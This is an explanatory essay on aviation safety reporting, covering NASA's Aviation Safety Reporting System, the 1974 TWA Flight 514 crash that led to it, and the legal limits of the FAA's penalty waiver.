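# Separating confidential safety reporting from enforcement in aviation

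## Why people hide mistakes from the authority that can punish them

Confidential safety reporting in aviation lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe their own mistakes without giving evidence against themselves to the authority that could punish them. The best-known American example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes US aviation safety rules and punishes breaches of them, pays for ASRS, but the space agency NASA has run it since 1976. The FAA and the airlines have since added other programs, some of which have an FAA official present when people discuss a report.

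The mistakes can be small. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's license, describes one in *Safe for Whom?*, an August 2026 CircleID essay on whether AI companies could use a similar reporting system. Accascina was flying in California near Class B airspace, the controlled zone around a major airport, which pilots may enter only with a controller's explicit permission. The controller said to "remain clear", but another radio call drowned out part of the transmission and Accascina understood "you are cleared". The aircraft clipped the corner of the zone, but nothing came of it.

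Radar could have shown a controller that an aircraft was somewhere it wasn't allowed to be, but only the pilot knew what had come through the headset. That was the useful information, because the same two phrases could get mixed up again on a busier day. But explaining it to the FAA would have meant admitting a violation to the agency that issues pilots' licenses and can take them away, so Accascina wrote to NASA instead.

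### Who can do what to whom

The FAA certifies pilots, mechanics, airlines and aircraft, runs air traffic control, and employs about 4,000 safety inspectors, according to *Ensuring Compliance From 35,000 Feet* (Mills, Koliba and Reiss, 2018), a study of how the agency oversees airlines. The FAA is therefore both the regulator and the employer of most air traffic controllers.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it doesn't write rules or issue fines. A 1974 law made it independent of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA. NASA does aeronautical research and has no power over anyone's license. Airlines hold their own FAA certificates and can discipline or dismiss their employees. Unions defend those employees against both the airline and the FAA.

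The FAA calls a license a "certificate." It can suspend a certificate temporarily or, as it explains in *Enforcement Actions*, revoke it if it decides that the holder is no longer qualified. A civil penalty is a fine, which the FAA typically uses against companies, according to the law firm Shackelford. Most people who face suspension or revocation can appeal to an NTSB judge, then to the full Board, and then to a federal appeals court.

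A slip like Accascina's does not have to end that way today. The pilots' association AOPA notes in *Enforcement Actions: What's at Risk* that the FAA has a Compliance Program for less serious cases. Citing a speech by an FAA official, Jackman (2017) reported in *Two Years On* that enforcement actions fell by 70% in the two years after the agency adopted the "compliance philosophy" behind the program. But the FAA chooses between the program and enforcement, and a pilot has to decide whether to confess before knowing which it will choose. Even a short suspension stops a professional pilot from working.

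### Why the small mistakes matter

Safety analysts want these stories because they can learn less from accidents than one might expect. Michal Tamuz of the University of Tennessee, who has studied how organizations learn from danger, gives several reasons in *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004), a chapter for the National Academy of Engineering. Airliners rarely crash, so investigators have few cases. In any single crash, it is hard to tell which conditions helped cause it and which were merely present. Once people have died, disputes over liability can also obscure what happened.

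Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are far more common than accidents. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) quotes Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University as saying that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. Very few of those errors lead to an accident. A near miss leaves no wreckage, so if the people involved say nothing, there is often nothing to investigate. Even when they do speak, the warning may not reach other airlines. Jeff Pardo recounts in Flying's *ASRS* that the 1974 crash that prompted the creation of ASRS came six weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash and told only their own company.

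### Why a regulator that punishes learns less

Tamuz argued in "Learning Disabilities for Regulators" (2001), and again in the 2004 chapter, that a regulator's power to punish interferes with its learning. When something goes wrong, an organization tends to use the same facts to discipline people and to work out what might cause the next accident. The people who hold those facts know this, so they disclose less if disclosure can lead to discipline. A regulator therefore has to trade its duty to hold people accountable against its duty to spot danger, because it cannot fully do both with the same information.

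The chapter's best example is a near collision in which the pilot has broken an air traffic rule. If the pilot reports it to the FAA's Near Midair Collision Reporting System, the report gives the FAA grounds for enforcement action. If the pilot sends the same account to ASRS, immunity may apply. The risk of enforcement gives the pilot a reason to withhold the facts from the FAA's system.

Besides making people afraid to report, enforcement affects how a regulator classifies the events it does learn about. Tamuz found that when two aircraft came too close, air traffic centers could log the event as an "operational error" if they held the controller responsible or as a "pilot deviation" if they held the pilot responsible. The two kinds of record went into separate databases, which made it harder to notice a common cause. In another case, controllers did not report a near miss over La Guardia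 Airport in New York because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. These categories exist to assign fault, so they are poorly suited to recording dangers that nobody caused through error. Immunity from punishment would not fix either problem, because both can occur when nobody is hiding anything.

Tamuz's evidence comes from interviews, documents and comparisons between systems, so it shows how fear suppresses reports but doesn't measure how many. Other work also suggests that fear discourages reporting. Dekker and Laursen, in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007), noted that the systems that had shifted to confidentiality all saw a huge increase in reports. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan interviewed fifteen biomedical laboratory workers and five aviation workers, and found the laboratory workers extremely reluctant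 to report safety incidents for fear of blame and stigma.

More reports do not automatically lead to more learning, although Dekker and Laursen describe a consensus that one follows from the other. The FAA has a program that promises not to punish controllers for mistakes they report. In 2012 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the program was collecting large amounts of data without using it effectively to improve safety, though a controllers' union official disputed the finding (Claims Journal, 2012). Removing the fear of punishment brings in reports, but someone with the authority to make changes still has to read them.

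### Confidentiality, immunity and separation

A reporting scheme can protect people in three ways, which discussions often fail to distinguish. Confidentiality limits who learns the reporter's name. Immunity limits the penalties the authority can impose. Institutional separation means that whoever receives the report has no power to punish.

Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. According to the FAA, NASA may not give it information that might identify a person involved, and the FAA may not ask for that information. Before a report enters the database, NASA removes whatever could show who sent it or whom it concerns. The FAA also offers limited immunity to people who file within ten days. It waives the penalty but can still find that a violation took place.

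Other arrangements offer only one of these protections. Under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP), an airline reports its own violation directly to the FAA, which can fine the airline but agrees to be more lenient if the airline works with it on a fix. The program doesn't separate reporting from enforcement or hide the airline's identity from the regulator.

A program can also offer confidentiality without leniency. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) pools reports from many airlines so the industry and the FAA can study them together. MITRE, a contractor, runs the searches and removes the airlines' names from the combined results. This hides the airlines' identities from the FAA, which can punish them. ASIAS itself waives no penalties, and any leniency comes earlier, from the program that received the original report.

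Separating investigation from enforcement does not by itself protect a crew that survives an accident and talks to the NTSB. The investigators cannot fine or suspend anyone, but the NTSB publishes its findings, and the FAA can still act against the crew.

Confidentiality, immunity and separation from enforcement each leave a different gap. A pilot with confidentiality but no immunity can still be punished if the FAA learns of the event from radar. A pilot with immunity but no confidentiality is safe from FAA punishment but may still be disciplined by an employer or sued. If reports go to a separate body but no rule stops it from passing names along, the pilot has to rely on that body's discretion.

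### Who reports, and whether they must

Safety reporting can also be mandatory. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires nuclear plant operators to report certain defined events, with airlines, which encourage their employees to volunteer what they know.

A legal duty to report removes the choice of whether to confess, at least for people who obey it. But the law must define which events count, and a nuclear plant can keep any others to itself. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, encourages plant managers to share those other events with it but does not require them to. Voluntary systems can accept anything a reporter finds worrying, but they can't reliably measure how often events happen. Tamuz points out that the number of reports rises and falls with people's incentives to file,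 so a jump in reports is weak evidence that flying has become more dangerous. For reliable counts, the FAA has used software in air traffic centers since 1986 to automatically detect aircraft flying too close together, though such software is much less useful for explaining why events happen.

What gets reported, and the reporter's motives, also depend on whether the reporter is a person or a company. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an airline's employees report to a committee of airline, FAA and usually union members. In the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP), the airline itself reports. A pilot can say what a garbled instruction sounded like, while an airline can disclose that its training manuals no longer match the regulations or that it has missed a required inspection on part of its fleet, which no single pilot would be likely to know. Individuals mostly worry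 about their licenses and jobs, while companies have fines, repair bills and their reputations to consider. One airline's compliance director told Mills and colleagues that the company was strategic about which corrective actions it recommended.

### The case for punishment

A serious argument for punishing mistakes is that penalties are meant to deter people who have not yet made them. A pilot who expects to lose a license for entering controlled airspace has a strong reason to ask the controller to repeat an unclear instruction. On this view, carelessness is partly a choice, and a regulator that forgives it will get more of it. According to a critic in Econlib's *Missing the Mark When Punishment Reinforces the Wrong Behavior*, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has taken a hard version of this position. Asked on television about a run of accidents and incidents, including one in which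 a private jet strayed onto an active runway in Chicago and forced an arriving airliner to break off its landing, Duffy reportedly said that pilots should lose their licenses for making mistakes.

A penalty can deter someone who is deciding whether to break a rule, but Accascina did not decide to mishear a controller. Although honest mistakes can be hard to tell from lazy ones, punishing both could discourage people from reporting. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety group, points out that some safety-critical data comes from voluntary reports by pilots, controllers and mechanics, not automatically from aircraft systems and sensors.

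How much deterrence the FAA loses by forgiving people who report their mistakes depends on how often it would have caught them anyway. Suppose it would discover one airspace violation in ten without help. A pilot who keeps quiet then runs a one-in-ten risk of a penalty. If the FAA also punishes pilots who confess, most will keep quiet, so punishing confessions adds almost nothing to the deterrent against careless flying. If the FAA waives the penalty for pilots who report, it gives up at most that one-in-ten deterrent and learns about some of the nine violations it would have missed.

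The same calculation explains why a waiver attracts reports. It protects people who might be caught, so it would be worthless if the FAA never caught anyone. Tamuz describes terse ASRS reports that pilots appear to have filed just to protect themselves. Other people send detailed accounts of dangerous events that involved no apparent violation, so they gain nothing from the waiver.

A second objection, which the arithmetic does not address, is that confidentiality keeps safety information from the public. The FAA's quarterly *Enforcement Reports* list closed cases in which a company paid a fine or had its certificate suspended or revoked, but a company that discloses a violation and escapes the penalty does not appear there. The law that protects ASAP and VDRP also prevents outsiders from getting reports made through those programs under freedom-of-information requests, and Mills and colleagues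 point out that passengers therefore cannot tell which airlines are safer. Injured people may be unable to get the evidence they would need to prove negligence. The protection is still expanding. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 FAA order that covers certain safety information from industry groups.

Mills and colleagues interviewed thirteen officials from the FAA, NASA, airlines and a trade association, and sat in on two ASAP committee meetings. They think leniency works only when backed by a credible threat of punishment, but they do not conclude that the FAA should abandon it. If a regulator relies on voluntary disclosure alone, and companies face no prospect of a fine or the loss of an operating certificate, the researchers expect those companies to go back to answering mainly to their shareholders.

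## The 1975 decision to send reports to NASA instead of the FAA

In the spring of 1975 the FAA asked pilots and controllers to send it reports of unsafe incidents, including ones in which they had broken a rule, and promised not to punish most of those who reported. By August it had agreed to let NASA collect the reports instead. Both decisions followed the crash of a Trans World Airlines jet in Virginia.

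### The crash of TWA Flight 514

Flight 514 left Columbus, Ohio, on the morning of December 1, 1974, with 85 passengers and seven crew members. It was heading for Washington National Airport, but strong crosswinds had stopped landings there, so the captain agreed to divert to Dulles. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the Boeing 727 was level at 7,000 feet, 44 nautical miles from Dulles, when a controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude.

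The captain announced that 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and the first officer, who was flying, started down immediately. They were in cloud, with high ground between them and the airport. It was safe to descend to 1,800 feet on this approach only after passing Round Hill, a checkpoint beyond that high ground. On the way down, the captain noticed that the approach chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the route from a radio beacon at Front Royal to Round Hill. But Flight 514 was arriving along a different line, so he decided the limit didn't apply.

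The aircraft sank a little below 1,800 feet in the turbulence. Seven seconds before impact, an alarm warned the crew that they were within 500 feet of the ground, and the captain called for more power. The aircraft hit the west slope of Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, roughly 25 nautical miles from Dulles. All 92 people on board died.

The captain and the controller had each thought the other was keeping the aircraft clear of the mountains. Controllers routinely steered flights off the published routes by radar. They had their own minimum altitudes for this, which pilots could learn only by asking. Pilots told the NTSB that they had grown used to this help and often didn't know exactly where they were relative to the terrain on their charts. The NTSB concluded that the captain expected a controller with radar to set an altitude limit unless the way down was clear.

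The FAA's witnesses disagreed. Under the agency's handbook, controllers had to set a limit or withhold the clearance if terrain stood in the way of a "radar arrival," a term the FAA had not defined. Another controller had steered Flight 514 onto its course more than 80 miles out, but the witnesses said that did not make the flight a radar arrival. In their view, the crew was navigating for itself and was responsible for avoiding the ground.

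The chart didn't help, because its side view showed 1,800 feet at a point six miles from the beacon at the Dulles end and left out Round Hill. The higher limits appeared only on the overhead view. About half an hour before the crash, another airline pilot who got a similar clearance far from Dulles asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed safely.

The FAA had known about the confusion for years. The Air Force raised it in 1967. In early 1970, the FAA's manual for pilots still advised them to begin descending to the "approach" altitude as soon as possible after getting a clearance. The FAA deleted that sentence in May without marking the change, and some pilots never noticed. In July, TWA wrote to the agency that the situation was potentially disastrous. The FAA issued a notice cautioning its controllers that December, but cancelled it the following June.

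The NTSB split three to two. The majority named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause and blamed that decision on unclear air traffic procedures, but added that the captain should have seen from the chart that 1,800 feet was not safe. It listed the FAA's failure to clear up the terminology as a contributing factor. The two dissenters saw nothing wrong with the terminology. They thought the controller had failed to follow the handbook, and that the captain should have stayed above the charted minimum or asked for clarification. The Board sent the FAA 14 recommendations. In its analysis, it also called for a common glossary and a single book of procedures for pilots and controllers.

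### The crew that got away with it

In October 1974 another crew approaching Dulles had expected to land on a different runway when a controller cleared them for runway 12. The captain saw 1,800 feet on the side view of the chart and descended to that altitude about 25 miles out, well before Round Hill. The crew landed without incident and realized what they had done only when they reviewed the approach afterward.

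The NTSB did not name the crew's airline, but *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an article in CALLBACK, the newsletter of NASA's reporting system, identifies it as United. The crew used a program that United had set up in January 1974 to let pilots report safety problems without giving their names. United promised not to punish anyone because of a report, and not to volunteer information to outside agencies that would identify the people involved.

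United then contacted the FAA at the Dulles tower, and its representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles from the airport and would usually watch the flight on radar. United also tested the chart on several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, and sent its crews a notice warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them "on their own." After taking these steps, it saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. Six weeks later, a Dulles controller cleared the TWA flight for approach when it was 44 miles from the airport.

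Contrary to the usual account, fear did not stop the United crew from reporting their close call, because United had already addressed that fear. The crew told only the airline, which then told the FAA staff in the Dulles tower. But nobody had the job of passing one airline's close call on to all the others. The NTSB noted that the FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe procedures around airports.

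At the NTSB's public hearing in early 1975, witnesses testified that people kept unsafe conditions from both the FAA and the airlines because they feared punishment, and recommended that the FAA set up a reporting system with immunity. The NTSB's accident report, adopted in November 1975, listed a reporting system among the changes the FAA had already made. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) nevertheless says that the recommendation came from the NTSB after its investigation.

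### An earlier promise of immunity

The Aviation Safety Reporting System's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the idea of voluntary incident reporting to the Second World War, when the military and the aviation industry came to value such reports, and to the 1958 hearings on the law that created the FAA. In 1966 Bobbie Allen, an American air safety official, proposed a way of sharing incident reports that would help everyone without harming anyone.

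From 1968 to 1971 the FAA offered immunity only to people who reported near midair collisions. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airlines' business, advised that after three years the reports had become repetitive and more would add little. That might be a fair reason to stop a statistical survey, but it is a poor reason to stop a warning system, because the next report might concern a place or procedure that nobody had mentioned before.

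The FAA and the people who had reported to it drew different lessons. The FAA decided that people's willingness to report depended largely on whether it could keep them, and anyone else they named, anonymous. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts a wider complaint from aviation groups, who believed that the FAA had not shared the data with them and had manipulated or omitted some of it. Its source is an article in the magazine of the pilots' association AOPA, which was fighting the FAA over immunity at the time. The article is therefore decent evidence of what pilots believed, but may not be the fairest account of what the FAA did. Pilots had also seen an FAA offer of immunity end.

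### The FAA tries again

After the TWA crash, Transportation Secretary Claude Brinegar appointed a panel to review how the FAA handled safety. The Secretary's Task Force on the FAA Safety Mission (1975) reported on April 30 and commended the agency for "reinstituting and expanding" no-fault reporting. The praise was not entirely independent, because the panel's executive secretary was James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, who had established the new program twelve days before the report while acting as head of the agency.

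The same panel also described why the program might struggle. The FAA needed close cooperation from airlines and pilots, the panel wrote, but could not escape its role as "judge and arbiter," which almost always brought a fear of punishment. The panel suggested that the FAA might eventually need separate organizations for regulating aviation and running air traffic control, but it did not suggest that someone else should receive the reports.

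The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) invited anyone to report a hazard in flight operations, air traffic control or aircraft movement on the ground. If a person involved in a violation reported it in writing within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved. The agency reasoned that people might otherwise keep quiet to protect a colleague. It excluded accidents, crimes, reckless operations, gross negligence and willful misconduct, and it kept the right to take "corrective or remedial action," which it did not regard as discipline.

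The weak point was that reports went to the FAA. Pilots were to mail them to its headquarters or leave them at any FAA office. The form had a box for requesting anonymity "to the extent permitted by law," with spaces below for a name and a signature. A pilot who wasn't sure whether the FAA would consider a mistake reckless could find out only by sending the agency a signed description of it. Controllers were in a worse position, since the FAA was also their employer.

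A year later, the FAA (1976) described the reaction frankly in its staff magazine. "Do you think pilots are stupid enough to cooperate," one pilot had written, adding that any who were should lose their licenses for mental incompetence. Dow said pilots seemed to feel it was "like putting the fox in charge of the chickens." Larry Youngren, who managed the program, said the key was to provide anonymity and convince people of it, but there had seemed to be no way to convince them while the FAA was in charge.

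Eisenbraun reports that most aviation organizations opposed the program, and quotes the AOPA magazine's comparison with citizens reluctant to help police officers who might then punish them. The groups that later negotiated over the NASA version included the airline pilots' union, the controllers' union, AOPA, the business aircraft operators' association and a consumer group. They objected mainly because they did not trust the FAA to hold the evidence, rather than because its promise was too small. The waiver covered everyone involved, which is about as much as a regulator can offer for an honest mistake.

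### How quickly the FAA gave up the reports

Eisenbraun writes that the FAA tried to run its program for about a year "without result" before signing an agreement with NASA in 1976. Documents from the time give a different timeline. The FAA's offer applied to incidents after April 30, 1975, and the agency expected to have its reporting forms ready around May 27. In June, NASA proposed taking over the program. The FAA discussed the idea with the main aviation groups in July, and the two agencies signed the agreement on August 15.

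The FAA kept receiving reports until NASA took over in April 1976, and by its own count it had about 1,500 serious ones by then. Pilots had had the forms for a few weeks at most when NASA wrote its proposal, so the FAA can't have turned to NASA because months had passed without a report. It more likely did so because the aviation groups had made it clear that they would not encourage their members to use the program, although the FAA was certainly hoping for more reports than it was getting.

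The idea of a confidential program without penalties seems to have come from inside the FAA. The NASA team gave most of the credit to James Rudolph, the associate administrator who issued the detailed rules for the FAA's version. The FAA kept his idea but gave NASA custody of the reports.

### Why the aviation groups accepted NASA

NASA was one of many organizations with no say over pilots' licenses, but it also had people who wanted the reports for their own work. At its Ames Research Center in California, a group including Charles Billings studied human factors, or how people's abilities and limits affect the way they operate machines. NASA was already working with some airlines whose pilots voluntarily reported unsafe situations, with their managers' approval and a promise of no discipline. Billings, who managed the Ames research program on human factors in aviation safety, took charge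 of the new system's daily operation.

At the July meeting the aviation groups told the FAA that they had no objection to NASA as long as it kept the FAA at arm's length. Eisenbraun lists two of the changes they asked for, which were that NASA leave the names of individual airlines out of its database and that it also leave out the make and model of the aircraft. The second change must have made the database less useful, because an instrument may be confusing in only one model. But the FAA needed the groups to recommend the system to their members, and the groups agreed.

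### The agreement of August 1975

According to CALLBACK, the agreement let NASA set the system's policy but left the FAA in control of the funding and the immunity. It therefore protected the reports better than the system itself, which the FAA could still weaken by withdrawing either.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), which set out the rules for the handover, granted immunity close to what the FAA had offered on its own. The deadline was still five days, but a person could now meet it with a short notice and send the full report within fifteen. The waiver still covered everyone involved in the incident, which the FAA came to regret and tried to cut back in 1979. In the most important change, the FAA could still punish reckless operation, gross negligence and willful misconduct, but only with evidence it had obtained independently of the report.

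NASA would hold the reports and would normally remove identifying details within a day or two. The FAA could ask whether anyone had reported a particular incident, but only within 45 days, and the record NASA used to answer would not contain the reporter's name. The exceptions were reports of crimes, which NASA would send to the Justice Department, and reports of accidents, which it would send to the NTSB. In both cases the names would be included and the FAA would be informed. Billings explained that the law did not allow NASA to protect people's identities in these cases.

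NASA would also analyze the reports. It was to report urgent hazards to the FAA promptly, without names, and periodically publish its findings for the FAA, the aviation industry and the public. This answered the old complaint about the near-collision study, because the FAA would no longer be the only organization with the data.

Finally, NASA would appoint an advisory committee with members from NASA, the FAA, the Defense Department, consumer groups and the aviation industry, including organizations whose members the FAA could punish. The committee would check that NASA kept its promise of confidentiality and would fully evaluate the system twice. Its first chairman was John Winant, president of the business aircraft operators' association.

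### The first three months

NASA took eight months to get ready. It held a competition for a contractor to process the reports and chose the Battelle Memorial Institute on April 6, 1976, nine days before the system opened. Battelle's staff of seven began processing reports only in July.

*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records 1,464 reports in the system's first three months, of which 1,407 were relevant to safety. The FAA had needed almost a year to collect about the same number. Pilots and other aircrew sent 62% of the reports to NASA, and controllers sent 34%.

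The move to NASA is nearly a test of what separation adds to immunity, since the penalty waiver changed so little, but other things changed too. The aviation groups had opposed the FAA's version and now recommended NASA's, and anonymity, which people previously had to request, became automatic. New programs also get publicity. These changes were mostly consequences of moving the reports to NASA, so it would be hard to separate their effects even with better data. But the rate of reporting rose fourfold, and it would be surprising if the change of recipient had little to do with such a large increase. NASA had expected about 10,000 reports a year, but received them at a rate of fewer than 6,000.

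According to the same report, about 99% of the people who wrote to NASA gave enough detail for it to contact them. This may be better evidence that people trusted NASA with their identities when they had not trusted the FAA. NASA asked for more personal information than the FAA had, including an address and a telephone number, so that its analysts could call people back. The FAA had often found reports too sketchy to act on and had wished it could follow up in the same way.

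The arrangement seemed to hinder enforcement only slightly. The FAA asked NASA about 169 incidents in those three months, and NASA had a report on file for only 16 of them. Billings and colleagues saw very few reports that suggested a deliberate violation and many that described an inadvertent one.

Some of the early reports concerned the kind of misunderstanding that had killed the people on Flight 514. On a moonless night, a controller cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet, then directed the pilot to turn toward some obstruction lights. The pilot asked three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. After landing, the pilot heard that pilots flying under visual rules were responsible for avoiding terrain even while a controller was steering them. It was the second such report from Las Vegas. NASA sent the FAA an alert, and the FAA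 told the Las Vegas tower to stop assigning these flights altitudes below the minimum. The FAA then began to consider whether the same rule was needed nationwide.

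## How a report to NASA is handled and what penalty it waives

A pilot who reports to NASA has to give a name, because the analysts may want to ask questions. NASA removes the name once they have finished. A regulation bars the FAA from using the report as evidence. The FAA also waives the penalty under certain conditions, even if it learns of the violation from someone else, but this waiver is only a policy. The FAA tried to abolish it in 1979, and pilots who rely on it sometimes lose their cases.

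### From the form to the database

A pilot who has clipped the corner of controlled airspace, as Accascina did, would report it on NASA's general form (controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have their own versions). The pilot would almost certainly send it online, since NASA receives more than 99% of its reports electronically. The top of the form, known as the identification strip, is for the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest is for describing what happened.

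According to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, its staff stamp each report with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They look for crimes and accidents, which NASA has to refer elsewhere, and for urgent hazards, such as a faulty navigation beacon. For these hazards, they remove the identifying details from the report and alert whoever can fix the problem. They also look for other accounts of the same event, perhaps from the controller, and combine them into one record.

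NASA keeps a few basic facts about every report, but its analysts study only some reports in detail. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017) lists the basic facts as the month, time of day, place, type of event, type of reporter, and make and model of aircraft. The analysts always study near midair collisions, aircraft heading toward the ground under control, critical equipment problems, serious conflicts on the ground and losses of control, but they might not choose a report from a pilot who clipped a corner of airspace.

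If a report is unclear, an analyst may telephone the pilot. According to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports needed a call in 1979, and analysts reached roughly 70% of those reporters. William Reynard, the program's former director, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that analysts are not allowed to call anyone else to check the account and don't have the resources to investigate. The database therefore records what people told NASA, which may differ from what happened.

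The analyst then removes the time-stamped strip and sends it back to the pilot as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy. The analyst also replaces the names of people and companies and any aircraft numbers in the story with neutral substitutes. NASA (2021) describes this as case-by-case work that takes operational expertise, presumably because an odd event at a small airport could identify a pilot even without names. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, issued in 1997, NASA normally finished within 72 hours unless it needed more information. In 2011 the FAA replaced that figure with "within a timely manner".

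The analyst's last step is to code the event with standard terms so that researchers can find it among thousands of others. In Reynard's time the codes covered factors that had enabled the event or were associated with it, and "recovery" factors that had kept it from becoming an accident. Someone else checks the coding, the record goes into a database that anyone can search, and NASA destroys the original. By then, only the strip the pilot holds connects the pilot to the report.

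### What NASA passes on with the name attached

NASA does not protect everyone who reports to it. The FAA's current circular keeps the 1975 exceptions, so NASA still sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB. The FAA receives both, with the names attached. Reynard writes that NASA tells these reporters what it has done with their reports and why they have lost their protection.

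Very few honest reporters will have committed a crime, but "accidents" include events that cause serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, even if nobody dies. A pilot who damages a wing on landing and reports it to NASA out of habit may be sending the FAA a signed admission that it is free to use.

### The evidence rule and the penalty waiver

Reynard borrows two terms from criminal law. "Use immunity" stops the authorities from using what a person has told them. "Transactional immunity" stops them from punishing the person for the event itself, however they found out about it. People who report to NASA get use immunity from a regulation and a limited form of transactional immunity from an FAA policy.

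Under section 91.25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA may not use a report to NASA, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action unless the information concerns an accident or a crime. This protection has no deadline and does not depend on the reporter's state of mind, so it applies to a report of a deliberate violation as fully as to a report of mishearing a controller. The FAA also states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

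But the regulation protects only the report. If a controller saw the same aircraft on radar, the FAA can investigate as though the pilot had never written to NASA. The waiver is for that situation. The FAA set out the current terms in Advisory Circular 00-46F in April 2021, noting that the document does not have the force of law. It will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension if:

- the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate";
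- it did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not lead to FAA action that revealed a lack of qualification or competence;
- no FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of aviation law or regulations during the five years before the event; and
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when they learned of it or should have.

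The waiver doesn't mention revocation, and it doesn't cover air traffic controllers, who have a separate program.

In 2011, the FAA added the words about learning of the violation. The law firm Shackelford points out that they matter most to mechanics, who may discover a mistake months after finishing the work. By then, the ten days allowed under the old wording would have run out.

The burden of proof falls on the reporter. Shackelford's *Aircraft Collision and Post-Collision Flight Without Inspection of Aircraft* describes a pilot who had a letter acknowledging some sort of filing but apparently never got the stamped strip back. The judge didn't think the pilot's testimony was enough, and the NTSB deferred to the judge. In 2009, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, also put the burden on the pilot in a case about two unauthorized flights into an air defense zone. NASA keeps no copy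 of the strip in order to protect reporters, so it is in a poor position to help one who has lost it.

Shackelford warns that even when the waiver applies, a finding of violation goes into the pilot's FAA file, although the pilot can keep flying. The finding also bars the pilot from another waiver for the next five years. Only a finding by the FAA has this effect, and a pilot can send NASA any number of reports without losing the protection.

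### What counts as inadvertent

The NTSB and the courts recognize a large category of violations that are neither deliberate nor inadvertent, and a pilot who commits one loses the waiver.

The usual test for inadvertence comes from *Ferguson*, a 1982 decision of the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court. Someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who balances the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if they never wanted it to spill, because they chose where to put it. Similarly, flying at the wrong height is inadvertent if the pilot misread the altimeter, but not if the pilot chose not to look at it.

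The NTSB's *Administrator v. Fausak* (1994) shows how much this can exclude. In April 1991 Louis Fausak flew a Cessna 172 in worsening weather from Addison to McKinney, Texas. The only approved instrument approach to McKinney required distance-measuring equipment, which Fausak knew the aircraft didn't have. Fausak claimed the plan was to land visually if the weather allowed and otherwise turn back. A judge accepted that Fausak had thought this was legal, and waived a 180-day suspension because of a timely report to NASA. The full Board reinstated the suspension. In the Board's view, the judge should have asked whether Fausak had made a purposeful choice, not whether Fausak had intended to break a rule, and accepting an instrument clearance without the right equipment was such a choice.

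The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016). Richard Boeta had flown a small jet from Texas to Florida through airspace where controllers keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000. The aircraft's operator needs FAA authorization to fly there, but the company that held it had given it up four months earlier without telling Boeta. FAA inspectors met the aircraft when it landed. Boeta reported to NASA within ten days, but the FAA suspended him for 60 days, and the NTSB upheld the suspension because Boeta "chose not to check" the paperwork.

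Two of the three appeals judges thought this defied common sense. They wrote that no regulation required Boeta to look at the authorization before each flight, and that Boeta had relied on something that seemed unchanged. They pointed out that the NTSB had once found a pilot's conduct inadvertent after the pilot failed to check the fuel tanks and ran out of fuel four miles from the destination. The dissenting judge, Stephen Higginson, argued that Boeta had good reason to check because the flight paperwork no longer came from the authorized company. In his view, not checking was like leaving the cup on the edge of the table.

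The ruling came nearly five years after Boeta's flight, and the judges were still divided. A pilot with ten days to decide whether to file can hardly be expected to predict the result. Accascina's misheard clearance seems similar to the misread altimeter. But if a pilot noticed that another call had blocked part of the message and flew on without asking the controller to repeat it, the FAA could argue that this was a choice.

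I think the majority had the better of the argument in *Boeta*, but the test itself is the larger difficulty.

Pilots often skip a check because it has never revealed a problem. Safety analysts want reports of this habit because other pilots probably share it. Yet the waiver is least dependable for those reports, so pilots who send them can count only on the evidence rule.

### How the FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979

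The original waiver covered everyone involved in an incident and had no such test. The FAA dropped its investigation once NASA confirmed it had a report on file.

On March 16, 1979, Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced a plan to abolish the waiver and keep only the promise of anonymity. As Eisenbraun recounts, Bond argued that NASA had proved it could protect people's identities, so those who filed reports no longer needed a waiver. Violators were escaping punishment for things that other people had seen them do. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond added that losing the reports would not matter much, since the FAA already knew about most of the problems in them.

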